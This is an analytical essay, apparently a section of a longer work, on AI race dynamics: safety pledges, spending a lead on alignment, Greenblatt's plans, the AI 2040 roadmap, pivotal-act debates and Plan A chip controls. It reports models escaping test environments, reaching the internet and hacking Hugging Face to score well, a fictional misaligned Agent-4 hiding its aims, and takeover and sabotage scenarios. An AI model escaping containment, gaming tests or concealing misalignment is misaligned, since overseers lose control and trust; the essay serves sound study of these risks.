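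If Gan's three laboratories all published their discoveries immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and so none would have a reason to hurry. This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's case for closure, but it depends on the three being the only possible builders and all wanting to avoid a disaster. In practice, publication would also help foreign rivals and careless newcomers. Real releases also come late and leave out much, so they may help followers without removing the leader's reason to race.

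### Safety promises that depend on competitors

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI made this commitment because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions.

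The 2013 model supports this reasoning. With five teams, m = 2, e = 1, and every team aware of the others' capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 38% if the second team joins the first without adding to its capability, because the nearest rival is then the third team. But the clause is hard to apply, because the lead has recently changed hands every few weeks, so several companies might qualify for help at the same time, and because OpenAI decides for itself whose values it shares.

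In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust the framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

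The case for this clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. This argument is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for loss of control, because each additional unaligned AGI is another chance of a catastrophe, even if a competitor is already running one. The clause could also produce the gradual cuts that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If every company promised only to stay slightly safer than the least careful one, that company would set the standard for all of them. The requirement to announce an adjustment is a useful check because outsiders could then object.

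In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Gan's results partly support Anthropic. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. The risk still falls in the main case, so stopping alone has some value. How rivals respond depends on the prize they are competing for, and Gan notes that they will not necessarily slow down too.

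The new condition also releases Anthropic from its promise in the situation where the models predict the most pressure to cut corners. If "significant" means even half a year, none of the recent leads among American laboratories would have been long enough to require a pause. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models, and it has a commercial reason to think they are close. It can still do more than its policy requires, as it did with the six-week delay it announced in November, three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 took first place.

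A company that promises to stop if its competitors stop gives them a reason to do so, unlike a policy that lets it relax its precautions when competitors are careless or carry on when they are close. But the promise achieves little if every company waits for another to stop first, or if none of them can check whether the others have stopped.

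## Spending a lead on safety

A leader can slow down without waiting for its rivals to do the same, if it is willing to let them catch up. Researchers call this burning the lead. The leader pauses or slows work on making its systems more capable, and moves staff and computers to safety work. If the followers keep their old pace, each month of a complete pause shortens the lead by a month. A leader that is four months ahead and works at half speed for four months has two months left.

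A pause helps only by adding to the safety work the leader would have done anyway. It adds a lot if safety work lacked people and chips that capability research was using. It also gives researchers one system to study for a while. Without a pause, they may understand a fault in one model just as the company replaces that model with one that has different faults.

A pause shorter than the alignment time (T) helps only if part of the work is useful by itself. Suppose a project has a three-month lead and a T of nine months. If Anthropic's "bumpers" essay is right that developers can test and retrain a model until the warning signs stop, three months would allow several more attempts, any of which might succeed. But if Soares is right that a team may have no method that works, three months may change nothing. The project would then have given up first place, perhaps to a less careful one, for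 no benefit.

A leader that pauses loses less of its lead if its followers depend on its work. Kokotajlo made this point about China in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. But a follower can still copy what the leader has already done, so it may not slow down much until it has caught up. If it can only copy, it would then be level with the leader but unable to pass it. This is reassuring if the leader stopped before it could build an AGI, but if it stopped afterwards, a careless follower that caught up would have an AGI too.

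### Greenblatt's five plans

How much time a leading project can spend on safety depends on who is willing to help it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, and estimates the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems take control from people.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Risk of takeover |
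|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures extra time | 1 to 3 years | Between A and E |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside the company cares, with little support | Whatever the team can manage with limited computing power | Between A and E |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none | 75% |

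The percentages are one researcher's judgment. Greenblatt has a good record on questions that can be checked. He came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest for AI forecasters, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But no past contest could test a forecast about AI takeover. The plans also differ in more than time, because a world that agreed to spend ten years on safety would probably be more careful in other ways. The difference between 7% and 75% therefore does not measure the effect of ten years alone.

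Greenblatt nevertheless thought that most effort should go into Plans C and D. This can make sense if the safest plans are unlikely to happen. As a hypothetical example, if better preparation would cut the risk by 20 percentage points in a situation that has a 50% chance of arising, that preparation lowers the overall risk by 10 points. An agreement that would cut the risk by 60 points but has only a 5% chance of happening lowers it by 3 points.

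The two to nine months in Plan C are longer than many recent leads between American laboratories, which ran from about three weeks to three and a half months. The average American lead over China, about seven months, is a better fit. But one company can spend that lead only if the other American companies slow down too.

### Plan C in AI 2040

In July 2026 Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and four others published the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Its recommended Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario also describes what the two countries might do without an agreement. In Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, called "burn the lead", the United States still races China but makes its companies take some precautions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these precautions could slow the companies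 by a few months at most, because the government would not let China win.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, another of the six, also drafted a roadmap for a single company under Plan C. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary by another writer, the roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads and that a competitor will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. It also assumes that the responsible company's leaders would accept a delay of several months, but lean towards continuing and would take a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chance of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft.

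The roadmap divides the company's work into four phases.

| Phase | When it begins | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | The company keeps it |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI systems make research staff about three times as productive | The company keeps it and has AI systems do more safety work |
| Pause | AI systems are capable enough to take over all AI research, but may not be aligned | The company spends most of it |
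| After the handoff | People let AI systems manage further AI development and safety work | The AI systems use what is left |

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI systems will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, the pause would begin around then.

### Why the pause comes late

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to save its lead because they expect a month of safety work to achieve more later. More capable AI systems can do more of the research. They are also better to study, since they are more similar to the systems that developers eventually have to align. A company that paused today would do its few months of research at roughly the present speed.

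This reasoning depends on reaching the pause safely. The *Distillation* says the roadmap tacitly assumes that weaker systems are much less likely to cause a catastrophe than those that come after the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen do accept some risk of losing control earlier in return for more time later.

The lead could also shrink while the company waits, because AI systems will speed up its rivals' research as well. If the company expects safety work to go three times as fast as normal now and ten times as fast later, waiting is worthwhile only if more than three tenths of the lead survives. For a six-month lead, more than 1.8 months would have to remain when the pause began. The company can't safely assume that enough would remain, because leads among American laboratories are short and a single good release by a rival could erase the whole lead.

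In some situations the roadmap recommends slowing down earlier. A company with a very long lead would have time to stop more than once. An early slowdown would also use up little of the American lead if American security were poor and China advanced mainly by using leaked American models and methods. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage by itself, which would give them more time in total before the handoff.

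Greenblatt and Larsen see less reason to delay the pause further. Smarter AI systems might produce research faster, but people would have to understand it before relying on it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck, so extra capability would add risk without adding much useful safety work.

### Keeping some of the lead

The company should save part of its lead for the AI systems that take over after the handoff. Those systems have to build aligned successors while staying ahead of careless competitors, or else slow those competitors down. If a careful successor takes six months to develop and a careless one takes four, the AI systems need a lead of at least two months. With a shorter lead, they would have to choose between being less careful and falling behind, which is the choice the company was trying to avoid.

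The company therefore has reason to pause for longer if it sees signs that its AI systems are secretly working against their developers, and for less time if it has strong competitors. Both could be true, and the company might then have no good option.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. They think companies will make their systems more capable too quickly and then hand over to them too late, because people want to stay involved. Companies may never deliberately hand over, and people may instead gradually lose influence as the AI systems' work becomes too fast to follow. A company would do better to decide in advance what level of capability should trigger the pause, and to measure when its systems reach that level.

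### Six months of faster safety work

AI systems could make a short pause worth much more than its length in months, but probably not in proportion to how fast they work. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less than capability research, because its results are harder to check. One of his rough estimates is

s = c^0.6,

where c is how many times faster AI systems make capability research and s is how many times faster they make safety research. If c is 3, s is 1.9, and if c is 15, s is 5.1. Over that whole range he expects safety research to go about three times as fast on average.

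Larsen's 80% range for c at the start of the pause is 5 to 100, and he is not confident even in that range. By the same formula, safety research would go 2.6 to 16 times as fast as normal. A tenfold speed-up would require a c of about 46. Greenblatt expects safety work to fall slightly further behind at such high speeds, so the formula may be too optimistic there.

In this invented example, a leader pauses for six months. The table shows how much work it can finish, measured in months of work at normal speed. The second column assumes that AI systems speed up all the work equally. The last two columns assume that a quarter of the work cannot be divided or sped up, and that the rest has to wait for it. The last column also assumes that the leader keeps two of the six months in reserve.

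| Speed of safety work | 6 months, all work sped up | 6 months, a quarter not sped up | 4 months, a quarter not sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 times normal | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 times normal | 60 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 24 | 16 |

To get the last two columns, let W be the total work in months at normal speed. If a quarter of the work stays at normal speed and the rest goes s times as fast, it takes W/4 + 3W/(4s) months. With s = 10, this is 0.325W, so six months is enough time for about 18.5 months of work at normal speed.

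At ten times the normal speed, six months would be just enough to solve the 18-month alignment problem used earlier. If the company reserves two of those months for its AI systems to use after the handoff, the remaining four are too few. No speed-up would make six months enough for a 30-month problem, because the quarter of the work that can't be sped up takes seven and a half months by itself.

The company could do better by finishing the slow quarter of the work before the pause. Six months would then be enough to finish the rest of a 24-month problem at three times the normal speed, or of an 80-month problem at ten times the normal speed. This is a good reason to start the slow work now. But some of it may be impossible to do in advance, because researchers may not know which concepts they need until they have an AGI to study.

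### Whether a few months could be enough

Kokotajlo thinks a few months is probably too little time for alignment, even with expert AI help. His main reason is that a capable, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer has to. A company can quickly correct an error it sees, but it may not discover hidden misalignment until it is too late.

Kokotajlo also expects several interruptions between present systems and superintelligence. Developers may have to stop, reconsider and repeat a training run with a different design, possibly more than once. Four stops of three months each would take a year. Precautions could also make training take longer, for example by using some of the computing power. Finally, he argues that hardly anything so difficult takes only three months, and he expects this to take more than a year.

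That last argument is weaker than the others because no past project had AI researchers who could think many times faster than people. At 100 times human speed, three months would allow 25 years of thought, the length of the longest pieces of work in Soares's hypothetical example. However, somebody would have to make sure these researchers were not hiding anything.

Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years. So his pessimism about short pauses comes largely from the time needed to get trustworthy AI researchers. If developers had them when the pause began, a pause of a few months might help much more than he expects.

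### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals begin 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain loses part of its lead before it has to decide how to use the rest.

In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models, in early 2027. OpenBrain soon builds a better model, so it keeps some of its lead. But China's main project can use the stolen model to speed up its own research, and it stays close behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

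The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee fears losing to China and continues after some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, the committee slows down. It brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. The government also moves much of the other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which recovers some of the lost time.

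The slowdown does not stop China's project from building a misaligned superintelligence, but that system has less computing power than the American one and agrees to a deal. The Americans survive largely because they keep their lead in computing power through the slowdown, even though they lose their lead in capability.

Even so, relying on the second ending as a plan would be unwise. Mowshowitz calls it a desperate last attempt, written to succeed in order to show that success was possible in theory. He also describes Plan C of *AI 2040* as roughly the same story, with somewhat more awareness of the danger. The theft is more useful to a real company, because it shows that a leader planning to pause for six months may find, when the time comes, that it has only two.

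### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, both times after its AI systems got past restrictions. It announced the earlier pause in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

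OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and stopped running its most advanced models internally. It strengthened its security during the pause and resumed both activities on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company did not announce this until 23 October.

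In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, a company would stop making its AI systems more capable but run them as much as it could on safety research. In the September pause, OpenAI instead stopped most internal use of its best models, apart from security tests, to repair known weaknesses in its computer systems. It therefore also lost the models' help with other work. Eleven days would be about 2% of the time needed for an alignment problem that takes 18 months to solve.

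OpenAI stopped even though its lead was very small. Two days after the September pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Epoch's analysts ranked level with GPT-6 Astra. This is some evidence that a company can stop in a close race, at least briefly. But both pauses followed failures that OpenAI could see and would have found hard to ignore. Kokotajlo worries about failures that a company cannot see, which would not force anyone to stop.

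Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is closer to spending a lead, because the company moved engineers from capability work to safety. The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lasted about seven weeks, so a six-week delay would use up most of a typical lead.

There is little evidence that rivals gained much from OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI on 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra. But at the usual rate of 14 points a year, 25 days of pauses would have set OpenAI back by only about 1 point, too little to explain the difference. The hold on its largest training run could have set it back further. Anthropic had also probably been developing its model since before the September pause.

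The effect of Anthropic's own delay will take longer to appear. The flagship was due to start pretraining in January 2027, so its release was still months away when the company announced the delay. Until that release, a rival could gain six weeks without anybody outside the two companies noticing.

We can't infer much from these pauses about what a company would do with an AGI. OpenAI resumed training within weeks, and Anthropic set a provisional date for resuming. Under Plan C, a company would have to stop when its best system could speed up nearly all of its research, which is also when continuing would be most profitable. The Insider's *OpenAI has resumed training its most powerful AI models* (2026, in Russian) called the September pause OpenAI's second in three months. Companies that pause this often at least learn how to do it, and their rivals can see that a short pause need not ruin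 a company.

### Letting a rival go ahead

A careful company could also stop improving its models for good and let a rival overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whichever company reached the handoff first. Greenblatt and Larsen call this option "self immolation" in their roadmap.

The company would no longer have to divide its staff and computers between safety and staying ahead. Giving up so much money and influence would also show governments and competitors that its warnings were sincere. A company that warns of disaster while releasing better models every few months is easier to dismiss.

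The obvious objection is that the winner might ignore the research. Greenblatt and Larsen take this seriously, but they point out that it is a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep racing. Whether it is right depends on how likely the rival is to use the help. In this invented example, the careful company has a 40% chance of building an aligned AGI if it stays in front. The rival has a 20% chance alone and a 60% chance if it uses the careful company's research. If u is the chance that it does so, letting it go ahead is better when

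0.6u + 0.2(1 − u) > 0.4,

which means that u has to be more than 50%. If the careful company's own chance were only 30%, a u above 25% would be enough. So the option is most attractive to a company that doubts its own ability to align an AGI in the time it has.

The research also has to work on another company's model. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging for a company that has fallen slightly behind. The methods might be less useful after a year, once the leading models had a different design. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause. The winner could solve this by giving the other company access to its models, but might not want to.

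A safety method is also easier to give away if it takes little time to apply. A rival might gladly accept a method that delays its AGI by a week but refuse one that takes six months, particularly if a third company is close behind. The careful company could therefore help more by making existing methods faster than by discovering a better method that nobody in a race would use.

Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite unlikely that any company would choose to be overtaken, because its chief executive would insist on staying ahead. They also find it quite plausible that, in hindsight, people will think that letting a competitor overtake was obviously the right thing to do. OpenAI's Charter makes a similar promise, but it covers only careful projects that share OpenAI's values. In Greenblatt and Larsen's scenario, the company going ahead may be the less careful one.

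## Preventing the later, unaligned system

Even if the leading project finishes an aligned AGI first, a follower may build an unaligned one a few months later. Under the fifth premise, this leads to a catastrophe. The premise is false if aligned systems could contain the unaligned one, or if somebody could stop other projects from building it.

### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a weak system is easy to make safe but does not prevent another lab, such as Facebook AI Research, from destroying the world with its own system six months later. He thinks the leading project has to use its AGI for a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop all the other projects, while few or none of them have an AGI of their own.

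His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be. He says that no one could respectably propose any of the pivotal acts he knows of.

He also thinks that no weak system could perform a pivotal act. If the task were that easy, people could already do it without AI. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. So the leader needs a system that can find plans no human would find. Such a system could also kill everyone, and like a nuclear reactor core, it stays safe only while its design keeps working.

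The developers also could not train the system by having it practise destroying the world's chips over and over, because people would notice the first failed attempts. They would have to train it on safe, inexpensive tasks and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a dangerous one.

If Yudkowsky is right, the alignment time, T, is the time needed to align a system strong enough to stop everybody else. If a leader could align an expert-level AGI in three months but needed three years to align one capable of a pivotal act, T would be three years. The methods described earlier for aligning early AGIs would then help only as a step towards aligning the stronger system.

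Part of his evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. But they were looking for a single decisive act, so their failure is little evidence of what many modest measures could do together.

### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he thinks people with aligned systems can reduce the danger by ordinary means, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI could do, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, aligned systems might repair the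 software flaws that an unaligned one would need to take over computers.

Better alignment research helps only if a careless builder adopts it, and a demonstration helps only if the builder can be persuaded. Using up the free energy is the only one of these measures that works without the builder's cooperation, so Christiano's reply depends on it most heavily once many projects can build an AGI.

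The two also disagree about which systems come first. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that can easily design nanotechnology and overpower everyone. Christiano expects less capable systems to transform research and development, or to kill people in more mundane ways, before such an AI exists. People would then have aligned helpers and practice with failures before they faced anything so powerful. Still, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of AI first having large effects. He sees a real chance that this takes only months, which would leave ordinary measures little time to work.

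Yudkowsky has replied that even if developers could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, somebody would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or everyone would die. His conclusion follows only if an attacker has a large advantage over an equally capable defender.

Christiano also objects that a laboratory would need overwhelming force to carry out many of the proposed pivotal acts, and that it could use the same force to dictate a new world order. States would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. A policy restricting powerful computers would be an unusual political success, but Christiano assigns it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky assigns to survival.

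Andrew Critch (2022) argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a laboratory could do harm merely by planning a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that a laboratory known to want to destroy everyone's chips would create a lot of fear. That fear would increase the enmity in the race models described earlier, and so the pressure to cut precautions. Critch prefers "pivotal processes", in which many people and institutions bring about the safe outcome together.

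Yudkowsky answered a proposal for international control by suggesting that its supporters first ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more infectious or deadly. He said that ought to be vastly simpler. His challenge is a fair test of political will, although inspectors could find a giant data centre more easily than a freezer of virus samples.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system". The new term leaves open what form the defence takes, but developers would still have to align an AI capable enough to run it. It describes the dispute better, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both want protection against unaligned AI but disagree about how much would be enough.

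### Attack, defence and the speed of takeoff

Karnofsky hopes that aligned systems will far outnumber misaligned ones. This could happen if a cheap alignment method worked even for very capable systems, so that most developers used it. If careful projects had equally good models and 16 times as much computing power as a careless one, their copies would outnumber its copies by about 16 to 1.

Whether that is enough depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose that each of 1,000 vital computer systems independently has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack. The chance that all of them withstand it is only 37%. But if the attacker had to break into at least five to cause a catastrophe, it would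 succeed less than 1% of the time. A flaw common to all 1,000 systems would remove this protection.

The balance between attack and defence also differs between weapons. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people could mostly manage misuse by weak actors, but that biological weapons may be an exception because attack may beat defence.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about containment. An OpenAI model under test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to try to do well on the test. Kokotajlo regards this as a real loss of control and expects systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. The model got past the defences of two technology companies without even trying to take over. But both companies survived and could study what had happened, so at least some failures come early enough to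 learn from, as Christiano expects.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the fifth premise describes a realistic danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. They think a more capable model gives its owner little extra power until people let it act in the world. They therefore care more about resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, than about who builds a powerful system first. They oppose confining AI to a few companies because a failure at one of them would affect everyone. They also expect defenders to benefit from the technology, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

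If AI spreads that slowly, a lead of a few months hardly matters, and defenders have years to prepare. This argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume a clever system is automatically powerful, but it is less convincing for a system that takes access without permission. The model that hacked Hugging Face did so without the company adopting it first.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much less hopeful about defence. He thinks good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good ones enough. Aligned systems could outnumber an unaligned one and still lose if their owners forbade the measures needed to stop it. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience would solve this. The remaining options he sees are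 all extreme: preventing all AGIs by force, letting friendly AGIs act even when people cannot correct them, or building a massive defence system.

| | Attack and defence | Speed of takeoff | What could prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One unaligned AGI defeats ordinary defences | Possibly too fast for people to react | A pivotal act |
| Christiano | Aligned systems can remove many of the attacker's opportunities | Gradual, but perhaps only months or years | Many ordinary measures |
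| Karnofsky | Defence probably holds if aligned systems far outnumber unaligned ones | Perhaps months from human level to far beyond it | Cheap alignment methods, standards and security |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Defenders can benefit from AI as well as attackers | Decades | Resilience |

### Four ways to end the danger

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for a company that uses up its lead describes four possible end states in which nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. The company's aligned AI systems would have to bring about one of them after the handoff.

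In one scenario, the company finds an alignment method that works for much more capable systems and gives it to its competitors. They will use it if the burden is small enough, and the world then has many aligned AIs under different owners. The company needs only a small lead, because it can stop competing once the method is ready. But this works badly against a project that is indifferent to safety and refuses even a small burden. It also leaves the danger Herd described, that one of the owners orders an aligned system to take over.

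If alignment remains expensive, competitors who are racing hard will not adopt it, and the company may try to outpace them all. Its precautions then slow it down at every step. Suppose each aligned system takes a fraction r longer to build than an unaligned one. In t months the leader makes t/(1 + r) months of progress at the follower's pace, so a lead of L months lasts until

t = L(1 + r)/r.

| Extra time for each aligned system | How long a 2-month lead lasts | How long a 7-month lead lasts |
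|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 months | 77 months |
| 25% | 10 months | 35 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 21 months |

If alignment adds 50% to development time, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2017, a typical lead among American laboratories would disappear within half a year. The leader would have to gain a decisive advantage before then. Greenblatt and Larsen imagine the race moving from software to nanotechnology, where it might go very quickly. If the leader won, one company or country would hold overwhelming power.

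The company could instead ask governments to stop its competitors. A law might bar everybody else from building powerful AI, or require everybody to use the expensive alignment method. The company's lead would then have to last only until governments had passed and enforced the law, but that could easily take more than a few months. Barring everybody else would also give the company a monopoly, which it has a commercial reason to seek whether or not its rivals are dangerous. Foreign projects could ignore the law unless their own governments agreed to it.

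The remaining end state is sabotage. The company's AI systems could hack competing projects or secretly make their AIs loyal to the company. In the most extreme version, the company takes over the world by superhuman persuasion or with an army. All of this probably requires a large capability advantage, because a rival with equally good AI could detect the attack and strike back.

However, a project that is behind can still sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a kind of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. States that expect this would have a reason not to try. Such deterrence could slow a race without a treaty, but a government that mistook an ordinary training run for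 a bid for dominance might start a war. Deterrence would also do little about small projects that no government had noticed.

| End state | Lead required | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a cheap alignment method | Small | Some projects do not use it, or use aligned AI to do harm |
| Outpacing all rivals | Very large, unless alignment is cheap | Extreme concentration of power, or a rival's attack |
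| Regulation | Long enough for governments to act | Monopoly at home and no effect abroad |
| Sabotage | Large advantage in capability | War, or a takeover by the saboteur |

With present leads of weeks or months, sharing looks like the most realistic option for a company acting alone, but it needs a method that takes few resources, and nobody has one yet. Greenblatt and Larsen also want the company to use its AI systems to gain time, for example by designing devices for verifying international agreements, searching for secret projects and demonstrating risks to governments. The roadmap also includes research on weapons for destroying data centres, though these weapons would be dangerous if an AI gained control of them.

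### Plan A of AI 2040

A slowdown that covers every project would remove the need for a large lead. AI 2040's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for one, and the AI Futures Project calls it the least bad plan it knows of. Under Plan A, the United States and China would forbid rapid, AI-driven improvement of AI. With such a deal, the leader would have to finish its alignment work before the agreement collapses or a secret project succeeds, rather than before its nearest rival catches up.

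According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because few companies design the chips and few factories make them. The governments would then trace existing chips through customer records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which the other side could inspect, so neither country would have to trust the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips.

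Inspectors would have to check that a data centre is doing what its owner declares, that it isn't also doing something large in secret, and that no large undeclared data centre exists. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours says the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The companies would also publish their research. Kokotajlo wants them to reveal "everything but the model weights", as he put it in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, though conversations with customers would stay private. Outsiders could then check whether a company was taking risks or giving its models hidden loyalties. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate.

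Publication under Plan A is nearly the opposite of the closure that Yudkowsky recommends. It deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no single project has an overwhelming lead. Publication is less dangerous under Plan A than in a race, because anyone who learned the methods would still need chips, and inspectors would be watching nearly all of them. It would still help anyone who has chips that inspectors aren't watching.

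Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would work on alignment in guarded data centres while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

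The world would keep building chips during a long pause. If the deal broke down after several years, Kokotajlo expects that the countries might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Plan A therefore requires that both sides be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without bloodshed.

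This threat would give both countries a strong reason to keep the agreement. But in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37 and AI does most other work, so destroying the new data centres would shut down much of the economy, even if the alarm turned out to be false.

Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the countries adopt Plan A. Greenblatt's 7% estimate, given earlier, covered only an AI takeover.

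### Hidden chips and cheaper algorithms

A government that wanted to cheat would use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had not found. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project's own *Additional research for Plan A* reports less confidence, since members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

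An adapted version of the earlier formula for falling training costs shows what the estimate depends on. If a secret project starts with a share *f* of the computing power that an unaligned AGI requires, and better methods divide this requirement by *a* each year, the project has enough after ln(1/*f*)/ln(*a*) years. The table assumes *f* is 1.5%.

| Computation needed falls each year by | Years until the hidden chips are enough |
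|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.4 |
| 3 times | 3.8 |
| 6 times | 2.3 |
| 16 times | 1.5 |

By this formula, the hidden chips remain too few to build an AGI for a decade only if methods improve no more than about 1.5-fold a year, which is much slower than most of the estimates given earlier for language models. The result also depends on f. If an AGI needed only a tenth of the country's chips at the start, the hidden ones would be 15% of the requirement, and they would be enough in less than five years even if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year. If it needed more chips than the whole country had, the hidden ones would take longer to become enough. So Plan A has to slow research on methods as well as control hardware.

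The plan includes significant attempts to prevent a later, unaligned system, according to a reply under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Another reader estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case controlling the data centres would slow most of it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay about the plan defended it on the ground that sudden, enormous improvements from small amounts of computing power have been rare. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it is less reassuring over a decade in which millions of expert-level AIs would be doing research, even with inspectors watching them.

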